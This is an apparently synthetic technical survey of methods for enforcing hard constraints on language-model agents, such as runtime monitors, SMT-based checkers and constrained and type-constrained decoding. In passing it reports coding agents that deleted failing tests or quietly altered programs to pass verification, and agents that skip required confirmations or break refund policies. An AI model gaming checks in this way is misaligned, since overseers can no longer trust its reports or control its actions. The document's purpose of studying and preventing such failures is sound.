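# Enforcing hard constraints on the code and tool calls of language-model agents

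## What is a hard constraint on an agent, and where can it be enforced?

A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as looking up a database record, sending an email or issuing a refund. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, decides whether to call a tool, and receives the result of any call as part of its input for the next round. Businesses use such agents to handle bookings and orders, and software teams use them to write code. Both uses involve some rules that allow no exceptions. Such a rule is a hard constraint, a condition that every output must satisfy on every valid input. Enforcing a hard constraint means building the system so that an output that breaks it never takes effect, whatever text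 the model produces.

A tool call is structured text in which the model names a function and gives its arguments. Ordinary software around the model parses that text and runs the function. The agent's trace is the ordered record of these calls, with their arguments and results. Many rules concern the trace, and violations of them are not visible in the finished work. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents on the contribution rules of software repositories, includes violations that an evaluator would miss by reading only the final patch.

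Agents also write programs. Program synthesis means automatically constructing a program from a description of what it should do. The model may write code that a user asked for, such as a sorting function, or a "planner" model may write the agent itself as a program that calls language models and tools at particular points.

### Two rules for a retail agent

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop in which a language model plays the customer and an agent answers using 15 tools. The shop has a policy, a written set of rules that the agent must follow. One rule is that the agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code, before doing anything else, even when the customer volunteers a user ID. Another is that the refund for a returned item must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card.

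Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, wrote both rules in a formal language. A hard constraint in a form that a machine can check is a specification. Spelled out, the two conditions are:

- **Authentication.** For every call `get_order_details(o)` at position *t* in the trace, there is an earlier position *s* < *t* at which the agent called `find_user_id_by_email` or `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, the call returned a user *u* and no error, and *u* owns order *o*.
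- **Refund.** For every call `return_delivered_order_items(o, items, p)`, either *p* is the payment method on record for order *o*, or *p* is a gift card in the profile of the customer who owns *o*.

The authentication condition is mainly about the order of calls. The refund condition is about an argument, *p*, and about data in the shop's database. The trace alone may not show whether the refund condition is met, since the agent may never have looked up how the customer paid. Kamath and colleagues' version of the refund condition is a little looser than the one above, because it accepts any payment identifier that contains "gift_card" and relies on the tool to reject a card that does not exist.

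*LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money sent to a Mastercard. The agent identified the customer, looked up the order, offered the Mastercard refund and got a clear yes. But the customer had paid with a gift card, so the policy forbids a refund to the Mastercard. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a call is well-formed from whether the agent may make it. The call for this refund would have been well-formed but forbidden.

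### Instructions and rewards

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to put it in the prompt. An agent whose rules are only in its prompt, with nothing to enforce them, is the unconstrained baseline. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the refund rule this way, and the model still tried to send a refund to a PayPal account for an order the customer had paid for by credit card. Across their tests, conformance (the share of tasks in which a model broke no formalised rule) was 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Those models date from 2025, but the problem persists in stronger ones released since. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, published in October 2026, found that most frontier agents produced working patches in 74.6% to 94.4% of runs, but the top model in its best configuration still violated about 30% of the repositories' policies.

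Prompting an agent and having a second model judge each action before it runs both make violations less likely. Doshi and colleagues object that an attacker may need only one success and can tailor the attack to the defence. They distinguish a requirement, which a model interprets as best it can, from a specification, which software can verify, and argue that enforcement should be independent of the agent.

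Reward is the other common tool. A developer scores the agent's behaviour on a set of examples and adjusts the agent, or the model inside it, to raise the average score. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, state precisely how a hard constraint differs from this. Treat the agent as a program *f* that turns an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*). Let *D* be the set of training examples and *R* a reward between 0 and 1. The task is then to find

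$$f^* = \arg\max_{f}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x_i \in D} R\big(x_i, f(x_i)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \forall x:\ \Phi(x) \Rightarrow \Psi\big(x, f(x)\big).$$

The left part is the average reward over a finite list of examples. The right part is the hard constraint, which requires that for every input *x* satisfying the precondition Φ, *x* and the output *f*(*x*) together satisfy the postcondition Ψ. For the retail agent, *x* can be the conversation and the trace so far, *f*(*x*) can be the next tool call, and Ψ can be the two conditions above.

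Even a large penalty in the reward does not guarantee that an agent will obey a hard constraint. Suppose an agent gains one point for each completed task and loses 20 for each misdirected refund. An agent that completes 950 tasks out of 1,000 and misdirects one refund scores 930, while a stricter agent that completes 900 and misdirects none scores 900, so the agent that broke the rule scores higher. A penalty of 100 would reverse the ranking, but a penalty of any size has no effect if no customer in the training examples asks for a forbidden refund. The reward may also fail to penalise a violation that did occur. In τ-bench, the agent receives full reward when the final database and the facts it told the customer are right, and Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve this while skipping the confirmation that the policy requires. Coding agents have exploited similar gaps. Banerjee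 and colleagues cite agents that deleted failing tests instead of fixing the bug, and others that quietly altered a program so that it would pass verification.

The constraint also has a weakness, because an agent that does nothing satisfies both retail rules. Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs that met their specifications earned very little reward, so the formula needs both halves.

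### Why testing cannot establish "for every input"

Dijkstra (1970) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that there are none. His example was a machine at his university with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones.

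Tests show even less about agents, whose inputs are free text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), a message of just ten tokens has about 10<sup>47</sup> variants. Agents' outputs are also random samples, so an agent that passes a test once may fail it the next time on the same input. Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts.

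Testing can put a statistical bound on the rate of violations if the test conversations resemble real ones. If 1,000 randomly sampled conversations contain no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which would mean 3,000 violations in a million conversations. The bound does not hold for customers who choose their messages to try to steal a refund, and those are the cases where it matters most.

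Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model, so the methods that enforce hard constraints leave the model as a black box and reason about something smaller outside it, such as a checker that every call must pass or the program the model has written.

### What a checker needs

**Preconditions and postconditions.** A precondition is what must be true before a program or tool runs, and a postcondition is what must be true of its result. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment tool. Its precondition is that the amount is positive and the payment method is valid, and its postcondition is that the tool returns a confirmation ID. If the precondition fails, the postcondition need not hold, so choosing the right precondition matters as much as choosing the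 right postcondition. For example, a refund rule with the precondition "the customer writes in English" would not protect requests written in French.

**Safety and liveness.** A safety property requires that something never happens, and a liveness property requires that something eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Any unfinished run can still satisfy a liveness property, because the required event may still happen. Both retail rules are safety properties, because a particular call violates them. "Every customer who asks for a refund eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.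 For example, "the program returns the correct answer" combines "it never finishes with a wrong answer" and "it finishes".

The distinction determines what a runtime monitor can do. Such a monitor inspects each proposed call and blocks it if it would break the specification. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proved that a mechanism that only watches a system's steps and stops the bad ones can enforce only safety properties, because it has no information about what the system will do next. For example, an agent might be required to close every file it opens. A monitor can block a forbidden call, but it cannot make the agent issue a missing one. The session may end while a file is open, so the monitor could guarantee the rule only by forbidding the agent to open files at all. Adding a deadline can turn this kind of requirement into a safety property. "The customer gets an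 answer within ten calls" is a safety property because an eleventh call without an answer is an identifiable bad step. The monitor still cannot write the answer, so it can only halt an agent that is about to miss the deadline.

**Soundness and completeness.** A checker is sound if it never accepts something that breaks the specification, and complete if it never rejects something that satisfies it. For the refund rule, a checker that blocks every refund is sound but useless, because it also blocks the legitimate ones. A checker that tests only whether the payment method is in the customer's profile is complete but unsound, because it allows every legitimate refund but would also have allowed the Mastercard refund. Hard constraints require soundness, and designers usually give up some completeness to get it. Sankar and colleagues made their monitor deny a call whenever data it needs are missing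 or malformed. They also gave it two rules stricter than the written policy. These rules alone accounted for 164 of the 1,702 calls it blocked on τ²-bench, and the policy may have allowed some of those 164.

Many checkers use an **SMT solver**, a program such as Z3 that decides whether any values of the variables make a formula true. Over the integers, "*x* > 3 and *x* < 5" is satisfiable because *x* can be 4, but "*x* > 3 and *x* < 4" is unsatisfiable. To check the tablet refund, the checker combines the refund condition with the facts that the original payment method is a gift card and *p* is the Mastercard. No values satisfy the combined formula, so the checker blocks the call.

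The same solver can prove that a statement holds for every input by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. Suppose a program sets the refund to the smaller of an item's list price and the amount paid, and the specification requires that a refund never exceed the amount paid. The solver searches for a price and a payment that violate this requirement. It finds the formula unsatisfiable, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many price and payment pairs. If the program refunded the list price instead, the solver would produce a counterexample, such as an item with a list price of $60 that the customer bought for $50. A solver may run out of time on harder formulas, and a sound checker has to treat a timeout as a refusal.

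### Five points of enforcement

A developer can place the check at any of five points between the model's first token and the agent's effect on the world.

| Where the check sits | What it guarantees | What access to the model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| While the model generates tokens | Every completed output has the property that the checker tests, such as valid syntax or correct types. | Control over sampling, and so the probabilities of the possible next tokens. |
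| On a finished program | The program meets its specification on every input that satisfies the precondition. | Only the text of the program. |
| Before a tool call runs | No call that would break the specification, given the trace so far, reaches the tool. | Only the proposed calls. |
| On a plan before it starts | Every execution that follows the plan satisfies the specification. | Only the text of the plan. |
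| On the agent program itself | The agent meets its specification on every valid input, whatever its models output. | Only the models' output text, unless the developer also wants to train them. |

The first row is the most demanding because constrained decoding needs the full set of token probabilities to remove tokens that would break a constraint before the model samples. Kamath and colleagues note that commercial providers do not expose these probabilities. With a closed model, either the provider applies the constraint on its own servers or the developer checks finished text. Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, regenerates parts of a call when it has the probabilities and whole calls when it does not.

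Each guarantee also depends on conditions outside the model. Sankar and colleagues proved that every call their monitor allows satisfies the formal policy. To conclude that the agent can never cause a forbidden change, they must also assume that the monitor's information about the database is accurate and that every consequential call passes through the monitor. An agent with an unmonitored route to the refund system could make forbidden changes there even though the theorem holds. The guarantee also applies only to the policy as people formalised and reviewed it.

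Checking a plan before it runs can take future steps into account, which a monitor cannot do under Schneider's result. In an example from He et al., an airline agent plans to look up a reservation, confirm that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancel. The policy also requires a check that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip. Their verifier examines every path through the plan and rejects it before the agent calls any tools, whereas a monitor would step in only at the cancellation, after the earlier calls. The guarantee covers only executions that follow the plan, and the model may deviate from it, so He et al. also use a runtime monitor.

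With a proof about the agent program, enforcement no longer depends on the model's cooperation. In SEVerA, for instance, the program checks each model output against a condition. If no sample passes, it uses the output of a simple fallback program that the system has already proved correct. The proof makes no assumption about the model's parameters, so it still holds after the model is retrained.

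## How can a constraint be enforced while the model is writing?

At each step, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler picks one token. Constrained decoding puts a constrainer, such as a parser or a type checker, between the model and the sampler, without changing the model's parameters.

### The masking loop

Generation repeats five steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and the text so far, and computes a score (a logit) for each token.
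2. The constrainer works out which tokens may come next. It keeps a state, such as "inside a tool name, after the first four tokens", so it does not have to reread the whole text.
3. The decoder sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity. This is the mask.
4. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Masked tokens get a probability of zero, and the permitted ones share the total in their original proportions.
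5. The sampler picks a token, and the constrainer updates its state.

Let *p*(*t*) be the model's probability for token *t*, and let *A*(*s*) be the set of tokens that the constrainer permits after the text *s*. The sampler then draws from

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u)} \ \text{ if } t \in A(s), \qquad p'(t) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The guarantee depends on how the constrainer defines *A*(*s*). Let *L* be the set of complete outputs that satisfy the constraint. A text *s* is a valid prefix if some continuation turns it into a member of *L*. A token belongs to *A*(*s*) if adding it to *s* gives another valid prefix, and the special token that ends generation belongs to *A*(*s*) only if *s* is already in *L*. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) explains why this definition is sufficient. The empty text is a valid prefix,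 every step preserves validity, and generation can end only at a member of *L*. The sampler always has a token to pick, because vocabularies include all the common single characters. This doesn't prove that generation will end, so the guarantee covers only outputs that the model finishes.

Suppose that the retail agent must identify a customer and may call only `find_user_id_by_email` or `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. Suppose also that the vocabulary splits these names into `find`, `_user`, `_id`, `_by` and then either `_email` or `_name` and `_zip`. The first four tokens are the same in both names, so at each of these steps the constrainer permits one token, which gets probability 1 whatever its score was. After `_by`, both names are still possible. With invented probabilities, the next step might look like this:

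| Next token | Model's probability | Permitted? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_phone` | 0.50 | No | 0 |
| `_email` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `_name` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.25 |
| All others | 0.10 | No | 0 |

If the sampler picks `_email`, the constrainer drops the other name, requires a closing quotation mark and switches to the email tool's argument format, which has a single text field. If the sampler picks `_name`, `_zip` must follow, and the arguments are a first name, last name and zip code.

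In this example, the model assigned half its probability to a phone lookup, which the shop does not offer. The mask forces the model to call a real tool instead, and three times out of four that will be an email lookup. The call has a valid form but may still be wrong, for example if the customer never gave an email address.

### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

The example left out that one token may contain the end of one grammar symbol and the start of the next. Grammars describe text in terms of symbols such as a quotation mark, a bracket or a tool name, while a model's tokens are strings that were common in its training text. After `_by`, the candidates from a real vocabulary might include `_e`, `_email` and `_email"`, which are all valid, and `_email"}`, which is invalid because the arguments are still missing. The constrainer therefore has to run every character of each candidate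 through the parser. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) point out in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that an earlier method could accept a long token that began correctly and ended incorrectly.

Vocabularies can contain more than 100,000 tokens, so checking every one at every step is slow. *XGrammar* (2024), an open-source engine, avoids most of this work by checking in advance the tokens whose validity doesn't depend on context. In JSON, a common text format for structured data that tool calls often use, the token `abc` is always valid inside a string. Whether `"}` is valid depends on what surrounds the string, because it may close an object only if the object already has all its required fields. For each position in the grammar, the engine stores which context-independent tokens are valid, and these tokens are the great majority. During generation, it checks only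 the context-dependent tokens while the graphics processor computes the model's next scores.

This preparation is worthwhile if many requests use the same grammar. But agents' requests often offer different tools, and each combination of tools needs its own grammar. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, simulated 100 requests, each with 500 tools drawn at random from a pool of 1,908. No two requests had the same complete grammar, but the engine could reuse 95.6% of the parts. XGrammar-2 therefore caches parts of grammars instead of whole ones, and it builds most of each cache only when generation reaches the relevant position. It also has a construct for tool calls, TagDispatch, which lets the model write free text until a registered tag appears, such as the marker that opens a call to a particular function. The engine then enforces that function's argument format until the call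 is complete, after which free text resumes.

An ablation on about 11,000 JSON formats shows a trade-off between the time taken to prepare a format and the time taken to compute each mask during generation. A basic version of the engine took almost five seconds to prepare a format and 46 microseconds to compute each mask. Building the cache on demand cut preparation to 612 milliseconds but raised the time per mask to 722 microseconds. Li, Dong and colleagues then added the shared cache and a compact way to represent repetition, without which a field limited to 500 characters would need a separate state for each character. With both additions, preparation took 5 milliseconds and each mask took 126 microseconds.

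Speed is no longer a serious objection to enforcing grammar-level constraints. On a set of realistic function calls, XGrammar-2 took about 10 milliseconds to prepare a grammar, while the original XGrammar took more than 1,000. A rival engine, llguidance, took about 250 microseconds per token in one common tool-call format and more than 1,000 in another. In the same study, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model serving one user produced 96 tokens per second, or roughly one every 10,000 microseconds. With XGrammar-2, complete requests to models of up to 8 billion parameters took at most 6% longer than unconstrained ones.

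### What the model providers guarantee

Developers who use a closed model rely on the provider to do the masking. The developer supplies a JSON Schema, which describes the fields an output must have and their types. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the company converts the schema to a grammar and recomputes which tokens are permitted after the model generates each one. On the company's own benchmark, one of its GPT-4o models followed complex schemas 93% of the time with training alone and 100% of the time with masking added.

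OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, promises that responses will follow the schema, with no missing fields and no values outside a permitted list. The schema can also set numerical ranges and text patterns, but the feature supports only part of JSON Schema and limits each schema to 5,000 properties and ten levels of nesting. According to the guide, the output may not match the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or the response reaches its length limit before it is complete. An application has to detect both cases before it uses the output.

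Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that a tool call's arguments follow the tool's schema and that the call names one of the available tools. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives the same kind of guarantee for ordinary responses, and lists the feature as generally available for models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.1. The guide to tool use describes a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. Without strict mode, Claude might supply the word "two". Anthropic says that with strict mode the response always contains `passengers: 2`, but the schema guarantees only a whole number, so `passengers: 3` would also pass.

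The same gap matters for the retail agent, because the forbidden Mastercard refund would satisfy even a schema that accepted only payment methods from the customer's profile.

### From grammars to types

Constrainers differ in how much they can keep track of. A regular expression, which describes a text pattern, needs only a fixed number of states. That is enough for a date, a zip code or a choice between tool names, but not for brackets nested to any depth, because the constrainer would have to keep count of the open ones. OpenAI gives this as its reason for using context-free grammars, which can describe an object that contains objects of the same kind. Their parsers use a stack to track the nesting.

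A context-free grammar can describe the syntax of most programming languages, but it does not record which variables a program has declared or what kind of value each one holds. The type system handles those. Mündler and colleagues examined programs that open-weight models had written without constraints in TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript, and found that 94% of the compilation errors were failed type checks and 6% were syntax errors.

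One of their examples is a function that tests whether a text is a whole number. CodeLlama 34B had written this much:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

Without a constraint, the model continued with `, 10)`. The syntax is valid, but the program does not compile because `parseInt` requires a string and `num` is a number. A compiler would report this error once the program was finished, but it cannot enforce the constraint during writing because it would reject even a valid prefix for its missing brackets. The constrainer has to determine whether the unfinished expression can still become a string.

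Mündler and colleagues built a prefix automaton to do this. An automaton reads text one character at a time and moves between states. Each state here records the piece of syntax in progress, the variables in scope with their types, and the type that the context requires. After `parseInt(num`, the state records that the current expression is a number and that the argument must be a string. The automaton is called a *prefix* automaton because every state it can reach has some path to a complete, well-typed program. So if the automaton still has a state after reading a prefix, that prefix can be completed.

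To keep this property, the constrainer must never enter a dead end, so it searches ahead in two stages. It first lists the types that the current expression could have without any further operation. For example, if the program has declared `x` as a number and `xy` as a string, an expression that so far reads `x` could be either. It then searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that lead from one type to another. From `number`, accessing the member `toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to `string`. Because this route exists, the constrainer permits `.toString`. No route begins with a comma, because that would leave the argument a number, so the constrainer rejects `, 10)`. CodeLlama then wrote `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

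The graph can be infinite because some methods produce ever more complicated function types, so the search skips types that look needlessly complex. It may therefore miss a route and reject a well-typed program, but any route it finds is real. This makes the constrainer sound but incomplete. The TypeScript version also covers only part of the language and requires some type annotations that the compiler treats as optional.

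Even with a fast search, running it on every token in the vocabulary exceeded a five-minute limit on every test problem. Mündler and colleagues instead sample a token first and check only that token. If it fails, they set its probability to zero and sample again. Each permitted token has the same probability as it would under a full mask. In tests with the smallest model, the first sample passed 99.4% of the time.

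### How much type constraints helped

Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The models wrote functions from descriptions, translated them from Python, and repaired programs that did not compile. The table gives results for HumanEval, where each model attempted each of 159 problems four times. The syntax column shows the best case for grammar constraints, in which they fix every program with a syntax error. The last two columns show the share of programs that passed all their tests, without and with type constraints.

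| Model | Failed to compile: unconstrained | Failed to compile: syntax constraints | Failed to compile: type constraints | Passed tests, writing | Passed tests, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 92 | 44 | 29.1% → 30.2% | 11.6% → 20.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 41 | 13 | 56.6% → 58.3% | 24.0% → 34.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 13 | 2 | 69.5% → 71.2% | 38.4% → 41.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 26 | 25 | 5 | 68.9% → 71.1% | 47.6% → 50.7% |
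| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 71 | 28 | 41.0% → 43.4% | 17.5% → 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 17 | 2 | 79.6% → 81.8% | 65.4% → 71.2% |

Across the six models, type constraints cut the number of newly written programs that failed to compile from 292 to 94 on HumanEval, and from 248 to 117 on MBPP. The effect on correctness was much smaller. Averaged over both problem sets, the share of programs that passed their tests rose in relative terms by 3.5% for writing, 5.0% for translation, and 37% for repair, where every starting program had a compilation error. The smaller gains for writing and translation make sense because most programs compiled without the constraints, and a program that compiles can still compute the wrong answer.

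These figures also depend on how the experiment handled the constrainer's gaps. Mündler and colleagues kept a model's unconstrained program if it compiled, and used the constrainer only to replace programs that had failed. They did this to imitate a constrainer that supports all of TypeScript, but it also meant that the constrainer could not spoil a program that was already good. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) found in a replication, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, that unconstrained decoding produced more correct programs.

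Some programs still failed to compile because the models never finished them. In one case, the constrainer stopped CodeLlama from calling a `sort` method on a number. The model wrote `.toString` instead and then added one string operation after another until it reached the output limit. Type constraints also raised the median time per problem by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, although the implementation was unoptimised Python.

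Larger models in the same family made fewer type errors (see the Gemma rows), and today's frontier models are far more capable than any of these. The case for type constraints is stronger in languages with stricter rules or less training data. Mündler and colleagues cite early 2025 tests in which 18% to 39% of leading models' Rust programs failed to compile, as did 40% to 60% of their OCaml and Haskell programs.

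### Programs that cannot crash

A well-typed program can still loop forever or fail while it runs, for instance by using a null reference. Li, Rahili and Zhao wanted to prevent both problems in code that a video game generates and runs during play, when no programmer is there to fix it.

Their constrainer is a context-sensitive parser, so what it accepts depends on what the program has already declared. It has a small grammar for each construct, such as a text expression or a list of arguments, instead of one grammar for the whole language. Each grammar has slots that the parser fills during generation. When the next item could be a text variable, for example, the parser inserts the names of the variables in scope that can yield text. When the program could continue in several ways, the parser starts a child parser for each one, which creates a tree. It prunes a branch as soon as the model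 writes something that does not fit it.

At each step the tree produces a regular expression for the next segment of the program. No text that matches this expression can be allowed to extend into a longer match. A plain pattern for whole numbers fails this requirement, because the model could always add another digit after `12`, and the constrainer could not determine when to move on. Li, Rahili and Zhao therefore add to the pattern the symbols that could come next, such as a closing bracket or a plus sign. The number is finished when the model writes one of them.

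Tokens can also straddle the boundary between two segments. The game's scripts contain the text `NewTalent({`, in which `({` is a single token, but the first segment ends after the `(`. The method handles this with token healing, which lets the last token of a segment match only in part. It then removes that token and requires the next segment to begin with the part that matched, so the model can choose `({` again as a whole.

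The parser ensures that programs are well-typed, but the run-time guarantee also depends on restrictions on the language and the game. The scripts are written in sLua, a strictly typed variant of Lua without empty references, recursive functions or data structures that can grow. The design also limits how many times a loop can run and how deeply effects can trigger one another. Each of the 55 functions the game offers must finish without an error in any game state if the call is well-typed. For example, a script cannot retrieve the selected enemy, since there may not be one. Instead, it passes an action to a function that carries it out if an enemy exists and reports failure otherwise. Under these conditions, Li, Rahili and Zhao proved that every script the method completes will finish running without errors.

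They tested this on Dungeon Crawl Infinite, a turn-based game they built in which players describe new abilities and a model writes the code. For each of eight descriptions, each method made ten attempts to generate a set of four abilities and up to four related effects. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder succeeded more often with constraints than without them, and more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The constrained model failed only when it had not finished a script after 1,500 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also graded the scripts for quality. Its own scripts, written with a chance to correct errors, scored 90 or more in 38 of 80 attempts, compared with 33 for the constrained model. The theorem does not cover quality, so a script for a poison spell that heals its target would satisfy it.

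Generation ran at 7.6 tokens per second, compared with 18.9 without constraints. Two standard methods ran at 2.0 and 1.5 because they had to convert a new regular expression into a full token mask for every segment.

### What a prefix cannot settle

All these methods need token probabilities, which commercial providers usually withhold. The strict modes of OpenAI and Anthropic support only JSON Schemas, so a developer who wants to constrain output with a type checker needs a model with open weights or more support from the provider.

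A more basic limit is that the constrainer must check unfinished text. Types suit this because later text can't fix a type error, just as it can't undo the violation of a safety property. Some rules about tool calls work the same way. If the constrainer can look up how a customer paid, it can mask the wrong payment method as the model writes the call. Kamath and colleagues' Agent-C uses masks to enforce policy rules of this kind.

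Most requirements on what a program computes are hard to enforce token by token, because almost any partial program can still be completed correctly. Suppose that a function must sort a list, and the model begins by reversing it. Later lines can still sort the list, so the text remains a valid prefix. A constrainer that checks whether a correct completion exists would therefore permit nearly every token until the function was about to end, and would then have to determine whether the whole program sorts every possible list. No algorithm can decide such questions for all programs in a general-purpose language, since it would also have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Li, Rahili and Zhao could guarantee that their scripts finish only because they had removed the language features that make termination undecidable. To establish that a program in an ordinary language sorts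 correctly, a checker needs the finished program and usually a proof.

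## When does constraining the decoder make the answers worse?

A mask guarantees that a finished output is valid, but it can change which valid output the model produces, because masking ignores how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid output.

### How masking changes the odds

Suppose a model starts its output with the token `A` 90% of the time and with `B` 10% of the time. Its continuation is valid only 1% of the time after `A`, but always valid after `B`. Either token can lead to a valid output, so the mask permits both.

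To see how often each token should come first, let the model write 1,000 outputs freely and throw away the invalid ones.

| First token | Outputs written | Valid outputs | Correct share | Share under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `A` | 900 | 9 | 8% | 90% |
| `B` | 100 | 100 | 92% | 10% |

With masking, nine in ten outputs start with `A`, and the mask then forces each of them into a continuation the model would rarely have written without masking.

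Let *p*(*t* | *s*) be the model's probability for token *t* after the text *s*. Let *c*(*st*) be the probability that the model, writing freely after *s* and *t*, would finish with a valid output. The correct probability for the next token is

$$p(t \mid s, \text{valid}) = \frac{p(t \mid s)\, c(st)}{\sum_{u} p(u \mid s)\, c(su)}.$$

Masking uses the same formula but replaces *c* with 1 wherever it is above zero. In the example, *c* is 0.01 after `A` and 1 after `B`, so masking uses 1 for both.

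Park, Wang and colleagues identified this bias in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) and demonstrated it in Mixtral 8x7B. They prompted the model for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model generated 0 as its first digit about half the time, after which the mask allowed only 00000.

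Computing *c* exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. The grammar's structure could shorten the sum, but the network's probability for each token depends on all the text before it, so there is no general shortcut. Rejection sampling, which throws away invalid outputs, gives the correct distribution, but it takes about nine attempts per valid output in the example and can take far more in practice. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to generate test scripts for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 fitted the grammar.

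### Correcting the distribution

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates *c* from the outputs it has already generated:

1. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every valid prefix, which amounts to ordinary masking.
2. It generates a complete output and records the probability of the tokens that the mask removed at each step.
3. It works backwards through that output. The new estimate for each prefix is the average of the estimates for its possible next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities, with removed tokens counting as zero.
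4. It generates the next output with the new estimates, and repeats.

Suppose the mask in the example removes the whole 99% at the token right after `A`. A single output that starts with `A` then lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.01, and the first token of the next output is drawn with the correct odds. When outputs go wrong much later and in many different ways, the algorithm needs many more outputs. Park and colleagues proved that the estimates converge on the true values, but on some problems they saw little improvement after 2,000 outputs.

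Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead revise one output repeatedly. Their method generates an output with masking, cuts it at a random point and regenerates the rest, again with masking. It then decides whether to keep the new version by comparing how probable the old and new versions are under the model, correcting for how often masking would propose each. If every cut in the example falls at the beginning, the method always accepts a switch from `A` to `B` but accepts a switch back only 1% of the time. Every version is valid, so the process can stop at any point. But reaching the right odds may take many rounds, because masking proposes `B` only one time in ten. The chance that the output starts with `A` would still be about 34% after ten rounds, and 9% after 40. They used the method to generate varied inputs for software testing, where the distribution matters. Their inputs exercised more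 of the tested code than those from masking or ASAp.

Sequential Monte Carlo develops several partial outputs, called particles, side by side. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. **Extend.** Add a token to each particle, using the mask.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each particle's weight by the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens at that step.
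3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, which copies some and drops others.

With ten particles, about nine start with `A` and one with `B`. At the next token, each `A` particle's weight falls to 0.01, while the `B` particle keeps a weight of 1. The nine `A` particles then have 0.09 of the total weight of 1.09, or 8%, which is the correct share. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten starts with `B`, and then resampling has no `B` particle to copy.

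The reweighting step can also include checks that are too slow to run on the whole vocabulary, such as running a partly written program on a test case. Loula and colleagues tested the method with ten particles and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on three tasks that had a grammar: stating a planning goal in a formal language, writing SQL queries, and designing molecules. They scored the molecules from 0 to 1 for drug-likeness.

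| Method | Planning goals | SQL queries | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 6.3% | 53.1% | 0.132 |
| Masking | 8.6% | 55.9% | 0.189 |
| Masking, with finished outputs reweighted | 8.3% | 59.7% | 0.228 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with extra checks | 41.9% | 62.0% | 0.577 |

Masking beat unconstrained generation on all three tasks, so its benefits outweighed its bias. Correcting the bias alone added less than four percentage points on SQL and nothing on planning goals. Most of the improvement on planning goals and molecules came from the extra checks and resampling. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the model also had to generate ten outputs for every answer.

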